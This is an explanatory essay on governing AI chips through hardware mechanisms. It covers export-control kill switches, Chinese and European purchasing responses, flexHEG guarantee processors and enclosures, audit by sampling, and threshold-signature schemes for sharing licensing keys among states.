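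Nvidia's reply is strongest against a secret back door in every GPU. CNAS had proposed an openly declared mechanism only on data-centre AI chips, which would not affect CT scanners. The warning about a single point of failure applies to CNAS's plan if one organisation holds the licensing key. It also applies to Nvidia's firmware signing key, which the company did not mention. Nvidia contrasted built-in switches with optional software that the user controls. However, IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia made its location tool compulsory for foreign neoclouds in November 2026.

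### What China bought afterwards

If Chinese officials feared a kill switch, their purchasing rules should show it. President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 to China in December 2025, but China was slow to let it in, and by May 2026 Nvidia had earned nothing from those sales. In July the Chinese government told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some if they explained how many they needed and why. The total would probably be under 200,000 (The Straits Times, 2026, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*), less than half of what the companies had requested (Zafar, 2026, *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*).

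The Chinese government also restricted how companies could use the chips. The Korean journalist 권 (2026), in *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진*, reported that companies could use H200s only to train models and had to run the finished models on Chinese chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. Each company was thought to have American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

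The Straits Times reports that Beijing delayed the chips to protect its own chip industry and had also cited cybersecurity risks. The training rule fits both motives. It guarantees Chinese chipmakers a market for running models, and if Washington somehow disabled the H200s, new training would stop but existing AI services would keep working. The rule about keeping chips abroad fits the industrial motive better, because it keeps American chips out of the Chinese market but leaves companies that train models on them in other countries dependent on them.

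Chinese companies have been shifting their spending to domestic chip suppliers, according to Li (2026), *China's AI chip buyers turn from Nvidia to local suppliers*. Analysts in Feng (2026), *Game-changer?*, say Beijing approved the H200s to ease a temporary shortage of training capacity while still aiming for self-sufficiency. American export controls had given China a strong reason to make its own chips before anyone worried about a kill switch in the H20. The H20 dispute probably added to that reason without changing the overall direction.

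Legal and illegal demand for Nvidia's chips also remains high. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators he believed smugglers were still getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Udinmwen points to a $2.8 million markup to explain why some buyers take the risk. This demand seems to be good but incomplete evidence against the third premise. The smuggled chips do not need licences and nobody can easily switch them off, so the markup does not show what buyers would pay for a chip that stops after six days without a signature from Washington.

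### Europe and the Gulf

China is an unusual test because the export rules are meant to keep the best chips out of China. Buyers in countries that the United States wants to supply are more important.

European politicians and businesses worry about depending on foreign technology. On 3 June 2026, before the Anthropic order, the European Commission proposed a "tech sovereignty" package with a second Chips Act and a Cloud and AI Development Act (European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026)). Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters, "We want to be sure nobody has a kill switch," according to TechRepublic's *EU Unveils 'Sovereignty Package' to Break Reliance on US, Chinese Tech*. In Euronews' *America can switch off the world's AI. Europe must adapt* (2026), Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European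 Parliament, wrote that Europe was becoming a digital colony between two AI empires. A survey in TechRadar's *75% of European businesses fear a US tech kill switch* found that three in four businesses feared an American shutoff as much as a ransomware attack.

Most of this concerns cloud services, software and AI models, and little of it has yet changed which chips Europeans buy. Companies from outside the EU provide more than 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to Commission figures in Daily Sabah's *EU unveils tech sovereignty package to advance own AI, cloud capacity*. Adshead (2026), in *Data dive*, puts the revenue gap that Europe's industrial policy would have to bridge at $2 trillion. Some Europeans also don't want to hurry, and IO+'s *EU wants to exclude U.S. tech. Defense warns of risks* (2026) reports opposition from the defence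 sector.

There is less evidence from the Gulf. In 2024 Bernabei and colleagues expected Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to be reluctant to join an American-led regime that might hold back their new AI industries. They also cite a French government commission that said President Biden's AI order would reinforce American dominance. Reluctance to join a regime is weaker evidence than a cancelled order, because a country can refuse to join and still buy the chips.

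A rough calculation shows why buyers can be worried and keep buying. If a government thinks there is a 3% chance each year that Washington will cut off its chips, and the chips last five years, the chance of a cutoff during that time is about 14%. On average it would come about halfway through the chips' life, so the expected loss is about 7% of their value. A rival chip that does 20% less work for the same money is a worse deal. But the calculation leaves out the timing. A cutoff would probably come during a crisis, when losing the chips would do a defence ministry or hospital system the most harm, so these buyers may accept a much worse chip.

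The balance could also change by the time the mechanisms exist. Winearls expects Europe's AI chips to be mostly American until 2030. On CNAS's estimates, chips with secure licensing would not become common before mid-2032. If buyers who worry that Washington could disable their chips start investing in alternatives now, they might have them at about the time it gains that ability.

### Whether single control defeats itself

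When a buyer moves to a chip without the mechanism, the enforcer loses the location report, the licence and the threat to refuse the next order. A move to European chips would weaken American control more than enforcement in general, because Europe could put its own mechanism in them. A move to Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, would probably weaken both.

Castro made a version of this argument against the RAND and CNAS proposals. He argued that kill switches would raise costs for American chipmakers, drive away foreign customers and leave less money for research, all to enforce controls that were unlikely to hold China back. He also accused Washington of a double standard, because American officials worry that China could use TikTok, drones, connected cars or port cranes against the United States and would be outraged by a foreign kill switch in American computers.

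Several of these points have answers:

- **Cost.** The mechanisms look cheap to build. The larger cost would be lost trust, which nobody has measured well.
- **Competitiveness.** Castro compares a chip that has a kill switch with the same chip without one. In some countries the real alternative is no American chip at all, and BIS suggested in 2023 that chips with built-in controls might escape some export restrictions. For those customers a mechanism could increase sales.
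- **Futility.** The scale of smuggling that Epoch AI estimates suggests that better enforcement would have an effect. It may have less as Chinese chips improve.
- **The double standard.** This criticism is fair, but what worries American officials about the cranes is that China alone might control them. That is a reason to reject foreign control by one party, and it would count for less if the users had a share in the decision.

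Castro found RAND's "fixed set", which limits how many chips can work together, much less controversial than licensing. He mainly objects to a power that someone can use repeatedly after the sale.

### The case for single control

Supporters of American control can reply that the alternatives are too slow. Bernabei and colleagues use the International Atomic Energy Agency as a guide to how long an international agency might take. Seven years passed between the first American proposals for international control of atomic energy in 1946 and the speech that started serious talks. States took three more years to agree on a statute, which came into force a year later. An AI agency that took as long would open in 2038 if the process started in 2027. A group of friendly states could move faster, and secure hardware will take years anyway, so there is some time to negotiate. But one government with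 legal authority over one dominant chipmaker could start almost immediately.

American control would also be subject to oversight. Members of the House questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December 2026, and senators questioned him in public two days later, according to Mollman. Congress can change the law that gives BIS its powers, and American companies can sue. An international body might not be accountable to anyone in particular. But Congress answers to American voters, so a Malaysian cloud company that lost its licences by mistake would have to ask for help from politicians who have no obligation to it.

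The last reason is rivalry with China. Warren and Tim Scott, who often disagree, both argued at the hearing that American chips must not strengthen China's military or help its companies get around the controls. An organisation in which China had a veto could not enforce a rule against China. If a Chinese company gives up on Nvidia, the controls have not obviously failed, since they are meant to keep it from having the chips. The harm would come later, if its orders helped Huawei catch up. Reiners notes that the Trump administration relaxed its chip controls in 2025 out of this concern.

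Control by one party therefore makes most sense for export rules that one country imposes on another, at least while the first country's chips remain much better, and far less sense for an agreement that both sides have to keep. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, use his answer to show why each side needs proof that the other is complying. A US-controlled switch in American chips would give the US government some of that proof but give the Chinese government none, and Chinese companies that accepted the chips would depend on the US government not to switch them off. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose instead that several parties approve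 any change to the rules, using hardware whose design all of them can inspect.

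## Open and auditable designs

The best-developed plan for hardware that rivals could all inspect is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. David Dalrymple, a researcher at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), came up with the concept. A memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), called for teams to build one. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) worked out a first design in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. ARIA then commissioned a three-part series, which appeared in April 2025.

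Two states that want to limit AI training usually can't find an inspector they both trust, and neither wants to show the other how its models work. With a flexHEG on every chip, each state's own hardware would do the inspector's job, checking compliance with the agreed rules and reporting only the result. This works only if each state can verify for itself what the device does, so the designers want the whole design to be public.

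### Inside the enclosure

Each AI chip sits in a sealed enclosure with its memory and a second, much smaller chip called the guarantee processor. In the strongest version, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can read it, encrypt it or block it. The guarantee processor's firmware contains the ruleset, and anyone with the right signatures can change the ruleset.

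The enclosure stops the owner from cutting out the guarantee processor. One design wraps the chips in a fine mesh of wires whose electrical properties change if someone drills through it. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off. When the sensors detect an intrusion, the device erases its secret keys. It could also destroy the AI chip, for example with a surge of voltage or a small charge of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot. A cheaper enclosure would only show signs of tampering, which is enough if inspectors visit and nobody needs to stop a violation immediately.

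Buyers would be alarmed by a self-destruct mechanism that someone else could set off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore proposes keeping the mechanism separate from the guarantee processor, so that no remote message can trigger it.

Building the enclosure may be the hardest part. It has to block tools while letting heat escape, and a B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. IBM and Private Machines sell enclosures for small security processors with the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American standard, and nobody has publicly broken the current models. But in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) think a determined state could probably defeat even the best enclosures available.

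### One computation, from request to refusal

Suppose the ruleset limits any training run to 5,000 operations (a real limit might be 10²⁶), and the owner is training a model on two chips, A and B. Petrie and Aarne describe a way of counting that would work roughly like this:

1. The owner's software submits the job. A's guarantee processor checks that its ruleset is up to date and that B is an approved partner, and the two guarantee processors exchange encryption keys.
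2. A does 2,000 operations. Its guarantee processor attaches the record "A: 2,000" to the result and sends both to B.
3. B does another 1,000 and returns its result with the record "A: 2,000, B: 1,000".
4. A's guarantee processor merges this with its own record, keeping the higher figure for each chip. The total is 3,000. A single running total would have added A's 2,000 to the incoming 3,000 and counted A's work twice.
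5. The owner asks to spend another 2,500 operations on the model. That would bring the total to 5,500, so the guarantee processor does not let the instructions through.

If the owner had asked for 1,500 operations, the job would have run. The guarantee processor could then have signed a certificate that the model took fewer than 5,000 operations, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. The records for a cluster of a million chips take up only about 30 megabytes.

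An owner could try to cheat by bringing in a half-trained model disguised as training data. The guarantee processor could require an auditor's signature on outside data, or delay its use. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten successive runs, and the delays between them would total more than two years.

The AI chip's design remains secret, so it might also give false results. The guarantee processor can catch this by redoing a random selection of the calculations. Petrie and Aarne want it to be powerful enough to recheck about 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's work. At that rate, a chip that falsified 1,000 results would have about a 0.5% chance of going undetected, as long as it could not predict which results the guarantee processor would check.

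Rules that only require counting operations are easier to enforce than rules that depend on the user's intention. A program that searches for security flaws looks the same whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them, so no processor inside the enclosure can detect which the user intends.

### Where the guarantee processor could go

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add these functions to AI chips:

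| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build it into the AI chip | Best security and access to data | Needs the chipmaker's help | 3.7 to 7.9 years |
| Add or replace a part in the machine | Other companies can make the part | Easier to separate from the chip | 2 to 4 years if it fits in easily |
| Change the firmware of existing processors | No new hardware | Outsiders cannot easily audit a closed chip | 2 to 4 years if it fits in easily |
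| Run software on the host computer | Quickest to start | Can prove what ran, but cannot stop the owner from running something else | Near-term |

The first estimate is one to four years to change the leading chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace the old ones in frontier work. If a manufacturer started at the end of 2026, the new chips would take over between September 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready by 2027, in time for a large wave of data-centre construction, but the built-in version cannot meet that date.

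Their preferred compromise is the network card, which connects each machine to the rest of the cluster. Traffic between machines passes through it, and Amazon already fits its own cards to Nvidia systems. But chips in the same machine can exchange data over direct links that bypass the card. The card would have to read the chips' memory to monitor them, and a skilled attacker might be able to falsify the data it read.

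Petrie and Aarne estimate that the whole research programme would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its four projects add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years of work, not counting the time needed to combine the results.

### Prototypes and money

The 2024 memo set a goal of convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. An early proof of concept used ordinary parts and cost less than $5,000 a unit, mostly for the AI processor, but its builders did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. Nobody appears to have announced a device that combines a secure enclosure, an open guarantee processor and automatic rule-checking on a frontier AI chip.

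Funders have paid for some early work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) describes a grant round devoted to the idea, with money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others. Tallinn also gave $100,000 for prototyping, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* page. A later call, Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, offered $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms in general. Longview was also considering a seed grant of the same size for an organisation that would produce working flexHEGs in two to three years. That looks optimistic, since Petrie and Aarne's range starts at $10 million, the most Longview would give.

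Some of the components are also useful outside AI governance. Jonathan H's job advertisement for the start-up TamperSec describes the company's enclosures as both protection against the theft of AI models and a tool for international governance. The US Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes a prototype, led by the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, that checks for a safe environment before it lets an Nvidia GPU process sensitive information. In both cases the owner wants the protection, so commercial and military buyers could pay for good enclosures without anyone having to agree on who should control a chip. However, these buyers have less reason to insist on an open design.

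### Why users distrust closed products

Over several decades, more than 100 countries bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland. In 2020 the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so that the two agencies could read customers' messages. Customers could choose their own keys, but they had no good way to check what the machine did with them. Foreign buyers of AI chips are in a similar position. Nvidia promises that its products contain no back doors, which may well be true, but the buyers can't verify it.

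Publishing a design does not always solve this. In 2006, the US standards agency, NIST, published Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers. It used two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. At each step, the generator multiplied P by a secret number to get its next secret number, and multiplied Q by the same secret number to get its output.

Anyone who had chosen the points so that P was e times Q, and had kept e secret, could multiply the output by e to get the generator's next secret number and everything it produced afterwards. The generator left out 16 bits of each output, so they would first have to try about 65,000 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time. Two Microsoft researchers pointed out this possibility in 2007. NIST withdrew the method in 2014, after leaked documents had strengthened suspicions that the National Security Agency (NSA) had planted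 the weakness. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, still treat the NSA's involvement as speculation, because nobody has publicly shown that the agency knew e.

The NSA had also influenced DES, a 1970s encryption standard, without explaining its changes. Many people suspected a back door there too, but researchers later found that the changes to its internal tables had strengthened it against an attack that was not yet public. Without an explanation, outsiders could not tell whether the design had been sabotaged or improved. Aarne and Petrie therefore want designers to publish the design and justify every choice in it to experts from the other side.

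### From published code to the chip in the rack

A government that has read all the flexHEG's code and found nothing wrong must still confirm that the devices in its data centres match that code.

The first link is from the code to the firmware. People write programs in a readable language, and a compiler turns them into the file of instructions that a processor runs. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same code with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. The government can compile the code itself and compare the result with the file that the key holder signed. If the files differ, someone has changed something. If they match, the signed file has no secret addition, unless the compiler adds one for everyone who uses it.

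That still leaves the question of which firmware a chip is running. Remote attestation can answer it, but it relies on a report from the chip being checked. A chip with a hidden circuit could report the correct firmware and do something else.

To check the circuits, inspectors can take finished chips apart, photograph the layers under a microscope and compare them with the published design. This destroys the chip, so they can only do it to a sample. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one device in every 1,000. If a factory produces n bad chips and inspectors sample a fraction p of the output, the chance of picking at least one bad chip is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

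| Bad chips | Chance that a sample of 1 in 1,000 includes one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Even then, the inspectors have to recognise the chip as bad. Aarne and Petrie say the most expensive steps, such as detailed imaging, might cover only some of the samples. If inspectors imaged one sample in ten, the chance of imaging at least one of the 1,000 bad chips would fall from 63% to 9.5%.

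Whether sampling is enough depends on what the attacker wants. A government that wanted to shut down a rival's computing would need a back door in a large share of the rival's chips, and sampling would probably expose it. Stealing a powerful AI model might take only one compromised device, which sampling would almost certainly miss. Aarne and Petrie also propose other safeguards, such as placing staff from each bloc in the factory and randomly allocating finished devices to customers, so that nobody could steer a compromised batch to a particular buyer.

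Sampling also cannot find a flaw in the design itself. If everyone approved a design with a subtle weakness, chips with that weakness would still match the design.

The biggest gap is that the AI chip beside the guarantee processor would remain closed. Nvidia would still hold the firmware signing key for its GPU, even if the guarantee processor were open. An open processor might help the owner, since all traffic passes through it and it could perhaps block an unwanted update or an "off" command. It could do little about a hidden circuit set to act on a certain date. Petrie and Aarne would like manufacturers to publish the designs of their security modules too, but few companies are likely to publish the design of a whole GPU.

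### What open projects have achieved

Several open projects show that parts of this are realistic.

seL4 is a kernel, the central part of an operating system, with a mathematical proof that its code does what its specification says. A computer has checked the proof. In a 2025 talk, Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, cited a programme run by DARPA, the US military research agency, as evidence that software can be completely free of exploitable bugs. Dalrymple was less confident about protecting hardware from physical attack, and the proof for seL4 assumes that the hardware works correctly. It also covers only the kernel. Adding Nvidia's drivers and proving them correct would take a lot more work, though Dalrymple thought AI might already be able to do some of it.

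OpenTitan is an open design for a root of trust, the small security chip that checks a machine's firmware before anything else runs. Google and several partners launched the project in 2019, and manufacturers have since made commercial chips from it. This is good evidence that a company can sell a security chip without keeping its design secret. The chips are not fully open, though, because the factory has to add some proprietary parts, including analogue circuits.

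Caliptra is a similar design that is built into larger data-centre chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed it together, so Nvidia has already worked with competitors on an open security component. Petrie and Aarne suggest both OpenTitan and Caliptra as starting points for a guarantee processor. Neither project monitors AI training or includes an enclosure that could withstand an attack by a state, so a flexHEG team would have to do most of the new work itself.

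### Three routes to trust between states

Aarne and Petrie describe three ways for states that distrust each other to settle on a design.

One option is to review an existing security module. The country that made it would hand over the design documents and code, and experts from the other side would question every design decision and take samples apart. This is the quickest option and could provide a temporary standard. But commercial security modules are often hard to separate from a company's other secret technology, and were rarely designed with a hostile state in mind.

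The two sides could design a mechanism together. Each would have to defend its proposals to the other, so an odd choice like the unexplained points in Dual_EC_DRBG would be questioned before it became part of the standard. Aarne and Petrie think this may be particularly important for the enclosure, because engineers have no proof for a wire mesh equivalent to the one for seL4. The drawback is that joint design would take time.

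In one design, each device would contain two guarantee processors that follow the same specification, one made by each of two rival blocs. The device would compare their outputs and lock if they differed. A back door in one processor would be of little use for breaking the rules, because the other processor's output would not match. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding. Aarne and Petrie give the example of security costs rising from 5% to 10% of the chip's price, which seems affordable.

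The third route has a serious weakness as protection against coercion. Using two processors prevents either bloc from secretly permitting something alone, but if the device locks whenever they disagree, either bloc can stop it by making its own processor give a wrong answer. A majority vote among three processors would solve this, because no single processor could approve a forbidden job or block a lawful one. However, it is not obvious who would make the third processor in a dispute between the United States and China.

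Both blocs would also have to trust whatever compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting it with nested enclosures from different blocs. They also consider having each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips, so that each has a reason to make them hard to break. They reject the same swap for guarantee processors, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing system and use it to restrict its rival.

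The routes can be combined by using a reviewed design for the processor and a new joint design for the enclosure. This seems the most practical choice because reviewers can check code and circuit designs much more thoroughly than they can check physical defences.

### A ban on secret levers

Dalrymple's requirements for a flexHEG rule out a hidden kill switch. The authority in charge can stop certain computations, but only under "transparently disclosed policies". The device must also never be usable for covert surveillance, whatever firmware it later receives.

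This would rule out the kind of deception that Crypto AG's customers suffered, but not an off-switch. A government could publish a rule that stopped every chip in Malaysia at midnight, and a flexHEG that enforced it would meet the requirement. Dalrymple also allows policies to contain some confidential data, such as the questions in a test of a model's hacking ability. That is sensible, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to get around them. But an official could abuse a secret test to block a model for other reasons.

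In the original plan, the rules would also limit future rules, so that no later update could add a kill switch or make the device report to an authority. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which Dalrymple co-authored, concludes that this is probably not feasible in early versions. Engineers would have to define "kill switch" and "back door" precisely enough for a machine to recognise them, then enforce those definitions with a layer of firmware that nobody could ever change, even to fix a mistake. The people with the power to set the rules might also decline to limit themselves.

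A simpler way to protect owners is to use flexHEGs only for verification. The device would sign statements about what the chip had done, the owner would decide whether to share them, and updates would be voluntary. Because the device would not enforce rules, nobody could use it to stop the chip. Other states would have to use ordinary means, such as sanctions, to respond to a violation or to an owner who stopped sharing statements.

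### One key, one master

Voluntary updates can't enforce a new rule, because an owner could choose not to install them. The designers therefore suggest that the guarantee processor could block the chip unless it receives an update regularly, perhaps every three months. Dalrymple would like to be able to change policies as often as every ten minutes, to respond to an AI emergency. Either way, a flexHEG with compulsory updates is a fail-closed off-switch, and the most important question is who can sign an update.

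Petrie and Aarne give a short program for this check. It takes a list of authorised signers and a number, k, and accepts the update if at least k different people on the list have validly signed it. Petrie and Aarne intend the list to include several parties, but the program works equally well with one name on the list and k set to 1.

Suppose the chips accept only rulesets signed by the US Commerce Department. The operator of a Malaysian data centre could read all the code, compile the firmware and confirm that it matched the signed file. The operator could also have a laboratory check that the circuits matched the published design. These checks would offer real protection against spying and hidden commands. They would also confirm that the Commerce Department could stop every chip in the building. The operator could write a fairer ruleset, but the chips would reject it without the department's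 signature.

Openness gives the owner some warning. A harsh new ruleset would be public, so the owner could object, and other countries could see what the US government was doing. But the Commerce Department could instead sign nothing for three months, and there would be no code to inspect.

Giving the only key to the chip's owner would prevent a single government from controlling the chip, but the owner could then use the key to remove any rule. A chip that must restrain its owner without giving one government that control needs more than one keyholder.

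## Dividing the keys among several holders

Suppose five states agree to license AI chips together, and any three of them can approve a licence. Each state could sign with its own key, and the chip would count the signatures. Or each could hold a share of a single key, and any three could use their shares to make one signature. Both are "3 of 5" threshold schemes, or "k of n" in general. The choice affects whether outsiders can see who signed and how easily states can join or leave.

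### Several separate signatures

When each state signs separately, the chip stores all five public keys and counts how many different states have sent valid signatures, as Petrie and Aarne's program for flexHEG updates does. If the chip counted repeats, one state could pass a "3 of 5" test by sending its signature three times.

Each state makes its own key and never has to share any part of it. Anyone who sees the licence can tell which states signed. The chip needs little extra hardware. With the type of signature that Petrie's off-switch blocks use, five public keys would take up less than 3,000 bits, and the same circuit could check the signatures one after another.

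### One key in shares

The other arrangement depends on secret sharing, a way to split a number so that a large enough group can recover it and a smaller group learns nothing. Take the toy secret key from the RSA example, which was 7, and suppose any two of three states should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random number, say 3, and gives state number x the remainder of 7 + 3x after division by 11:

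- State 1 gets 10, because 7 + 3 = 10.
- State 2 gets 2, because 7 + 6 = 13.
- State 3 gets 5, because 7 + 9 = 16.

States 1 and 2 can recover the key by doubling state 1's share and subtracting state 2's, which cancels out the random number. The result is 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11. Other pairs can do a similar calculation. State 1 learns nothing on its own, because its share of 10 fits every possible key from 0 to 10, each with a different random number. To require three states instead of two, the dealer would add a second random number, multiplied by x².

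Recovering the key creates a new problem, since whoever does the calculation then has the whole key and can sign alone. A threshold signature avoids this because the holders never put the key back together. The idea is easiest to see when there are only two states and both must take part. The dealer splits 7 into 3 and 4 and gives one part to each. To sign the message "4":

- One state raises 4 to the 3rd power and sends the remainder after division by 33, which is 31.
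- The other raises 4 to the 4th power and sends the remainder, which is 25.
- Anyone can multiply the two. Since 31 × 25 = 775 = 33 × 23 + 16, the signature is 16.

A single issuer with the key 7 would have produced the same signature, and the chip checks it the same way. With keys of realistic size, neither state could work out the other's share from the number the other sent.

Practical schemes do this for any k of n holders. *A Comprehensive Survey of Threshold Signatures* (2023) formally defines the secrecy requirement to mean that a group smaller than the threshold learns nothing its members didn't already know. The IETF, which maintains technical standards for the internet, has hosted a full specification of one scheme, FROST, since June 2024. FROST's signers exchange messages in two rounds, and the scheme is secure as long as an attacker controls fewer than k of them.

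### What outsiders can see

The US standards agency, NIST, is collecting threshold schemes that could become reference material for others. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) asks for schemes whose output is interchangeable with that of ordinary schemes. *Asynchronous BFT Asset Transfer* (2024), a paper on digital payments, notes that checking a threshold signature requires only one public key, however many people signed.

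Dividing a secret key into shares is useful for a chip with a public key built into its circuits, as in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Five states could each hold a share of the matching secret key without any change to the chip's design. They could later issue new shares to a different group and keep the same public key, so a state could join or leave after the chips were in use. Former members would have to delete their old shares, and nobody could be sure that they had. If the circuits contained five separate public keys instead, the membership would be fixed for the life of the chip.

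The disadvantage is that a chip cannot distinguish a signature by three states from one by a single person who has the whole key. A buyer therefore has to trust that someone divided the key and kept no copy. The holders can instead generate their shares together, so that the whole key never exists in one place, but outsiders still have to trust that they did so.

Some threshold signatures also hide who signed. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (2023) distinguishes accountable schemes, which reveal every signer, from private ones, which reveal nothing about the group. It also describes a 2022 compromise in which only someone with a tracing key can identify the signers. Accountable schemes seem much better for chip licences, because if a smuggled chip turns up with a valid licence, other states will want to know who approved it.

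Shared keys are also less ready for quantum-resistant signatures, which Petrie and Aarne recommend because a quantum computer might eventually forge current signatures. By October 2026, NIST had received 60 previews of proposed schemes, not all of them for signatures. Several would share the key for ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant signature standard, but NIST had not yet confirmed when full submissions were due. Separate signatures need no new cryptography, and they look like the better place to start for a handful of states and a chip with updatable firmware.

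### Why protection against one abuse weakens protection against another

Suppose a fail-closed chip, which stops unless permission keeps arriving, needs k of n signatures to run. The keyholders could abuse their power in two ways. They could license a chip that ought to stop, which takes k of them. Or they could stop a chip that ought to run, by refusing to sign. If r holders refuse, n − r are left, and the chip stops when n − r is less than k. The smallest number that can stop it is therefore n − k + 1. Adding the two numbers gives:

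k + (n − k + 1) = n + 1

The total does not depend on k. Every increase in k means that it takes one more holder to license a violator and one fewer to cut off a lawful owner. With five holders, the total is always six:

| Signatures needed (k) | Holders needed to license a violator | Holders needed to stop a lawful chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

A key holder can fail to sign by accident. If the rule requires all five signatures and one state's signing office loses power for long enough, every chip stops.

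Changing to a fail-open chip, which runs until k holders tell it to stop, would not help. It would only swap the last two columns, and the owner might be able to block the stop message.

Adding holders helps, because each one raises the total by one. With seven holders and k = 4, either abuse takes four holders, instead of three when there are five. But an extra holder adds protection only if it makes its own decisions. Seven states will also usually take longer to agree than five.

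In some schemes, the number of holders needed to forge a licence plus the number needed to stop the chip is less than n + 1. *LaTSEC* (2026) proposes a threshold signature, based on quantum-resistant mathematics, that lets designers set the number of corrupt holders it can withstand separately from the number needed to sign. Suppose four of five holders must sign, but the scheme guarantees security against only two corrupt ones. Three might then be able to forge a licence, and two could still stop the chip by refusing to sign, so the total is five instead of six.

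In a joint signature, a holder can also refuse covertly by pretending to cooperate but sending a false contribution that spoils the result. LaTSEC identifies the holders responsible. This is easy with separate signatures, because everyone can see whose signature is missing or invalid.

### When one state's licence is enough

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a chip could accept a licence from any one of a set of major states. Under this rule (the k = 1 row of the table), no single member can cut off another. A country outside the set is less secure, but it needs only one member willing to help.

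The same rule lets any member license a violator, including itself. A state that broke an agreed limit on training runs could keep its own data centres running, and a smuggler would need only one corrupt or sympathetic licensing office. The rule could still stop a group that no government wanted to help, such as a terrorist organisation, but it would not enforce an agreement among the member states.

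If a region lock stops a chip when it can't reach a trusted landmark server, whoever runs the server can disable the chip by ignoring its messages. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests letting chips use landmarks from several states, so that no single state could do this. It also suggests letting chips send their messages anonymously, so that landmark operators couldn't tell which ones to ignore. An operator might respond by refusing to answer any chip that didn't identify itself.

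### When every state must agree

Other proposals would require every keyholder to approve. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes digital "votes" and "vetoes" over large uses of computing power, with chips that start a job only after all the parties have signed it. The paper compares this to permissive action links, the code locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, and says it may be justified only in extreme scenarios. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists the same idea among the features an alliance of chip-producing states could require.

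In both proposals, the signatures control particular training runs. A state that refuses to sign can stop a project, which may be costly, but the chips can still be used for other work. This veto is therefore much less dangerous than one over whether the chips run at all.

Using different thresholds for different decisions could ease this trade-off. One signature might be enough to keep a chip running for ordinary purposes, while a very large training run might need all five. The total is still six in each case, but the states can choose which mistake they would rather risk. Wrongly stopping a hospital's chips is probably worse than wrongly licensing them, while the reverse may be true for a dangerous training run. The chip would have to recognise a large training run. A flexHEG might be able to do this by counting operations, but a simple licence check could not.

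Petrie and Aarne propose something similar for updates. Replacing the whole system might require a supermajority, while changing a number within a permitted range might require fewer signatures. For example, the states could agree unanimously that the limit on training must stay between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations, then let any three of the five adjust it within that range.

### Approvers and votes

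A licence affects one chip, but a ruleset affects every flexHEG device that uses it, so states will care even more about who can change the rules. In an appendix to their 2025 report, Aarne and Petrie recommend that a small group of major states or blocs, called approvers, all sign any new ruleset. Each ruleset would expire after a time, perhaps three months, unless a smaller number of approvers extended it.

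Requiring every approver's signature protects each one from rules that the others might design to hurt it. It also lets the approver least worried about AI decide how strict the rules can become. If four of five approvers want to ban a type of training, the fifth can block the ban. The most cautious approver can likewise block any relaxation of the rules. Unanimity therefore gives a lot of weight to the rules the chips start with.

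States without a veto may see little reason to join. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a group of smaller states could act together as one approver. A shared key would suit this well, since the group could choose how many of its members must agree, and the chips would check only one signature.

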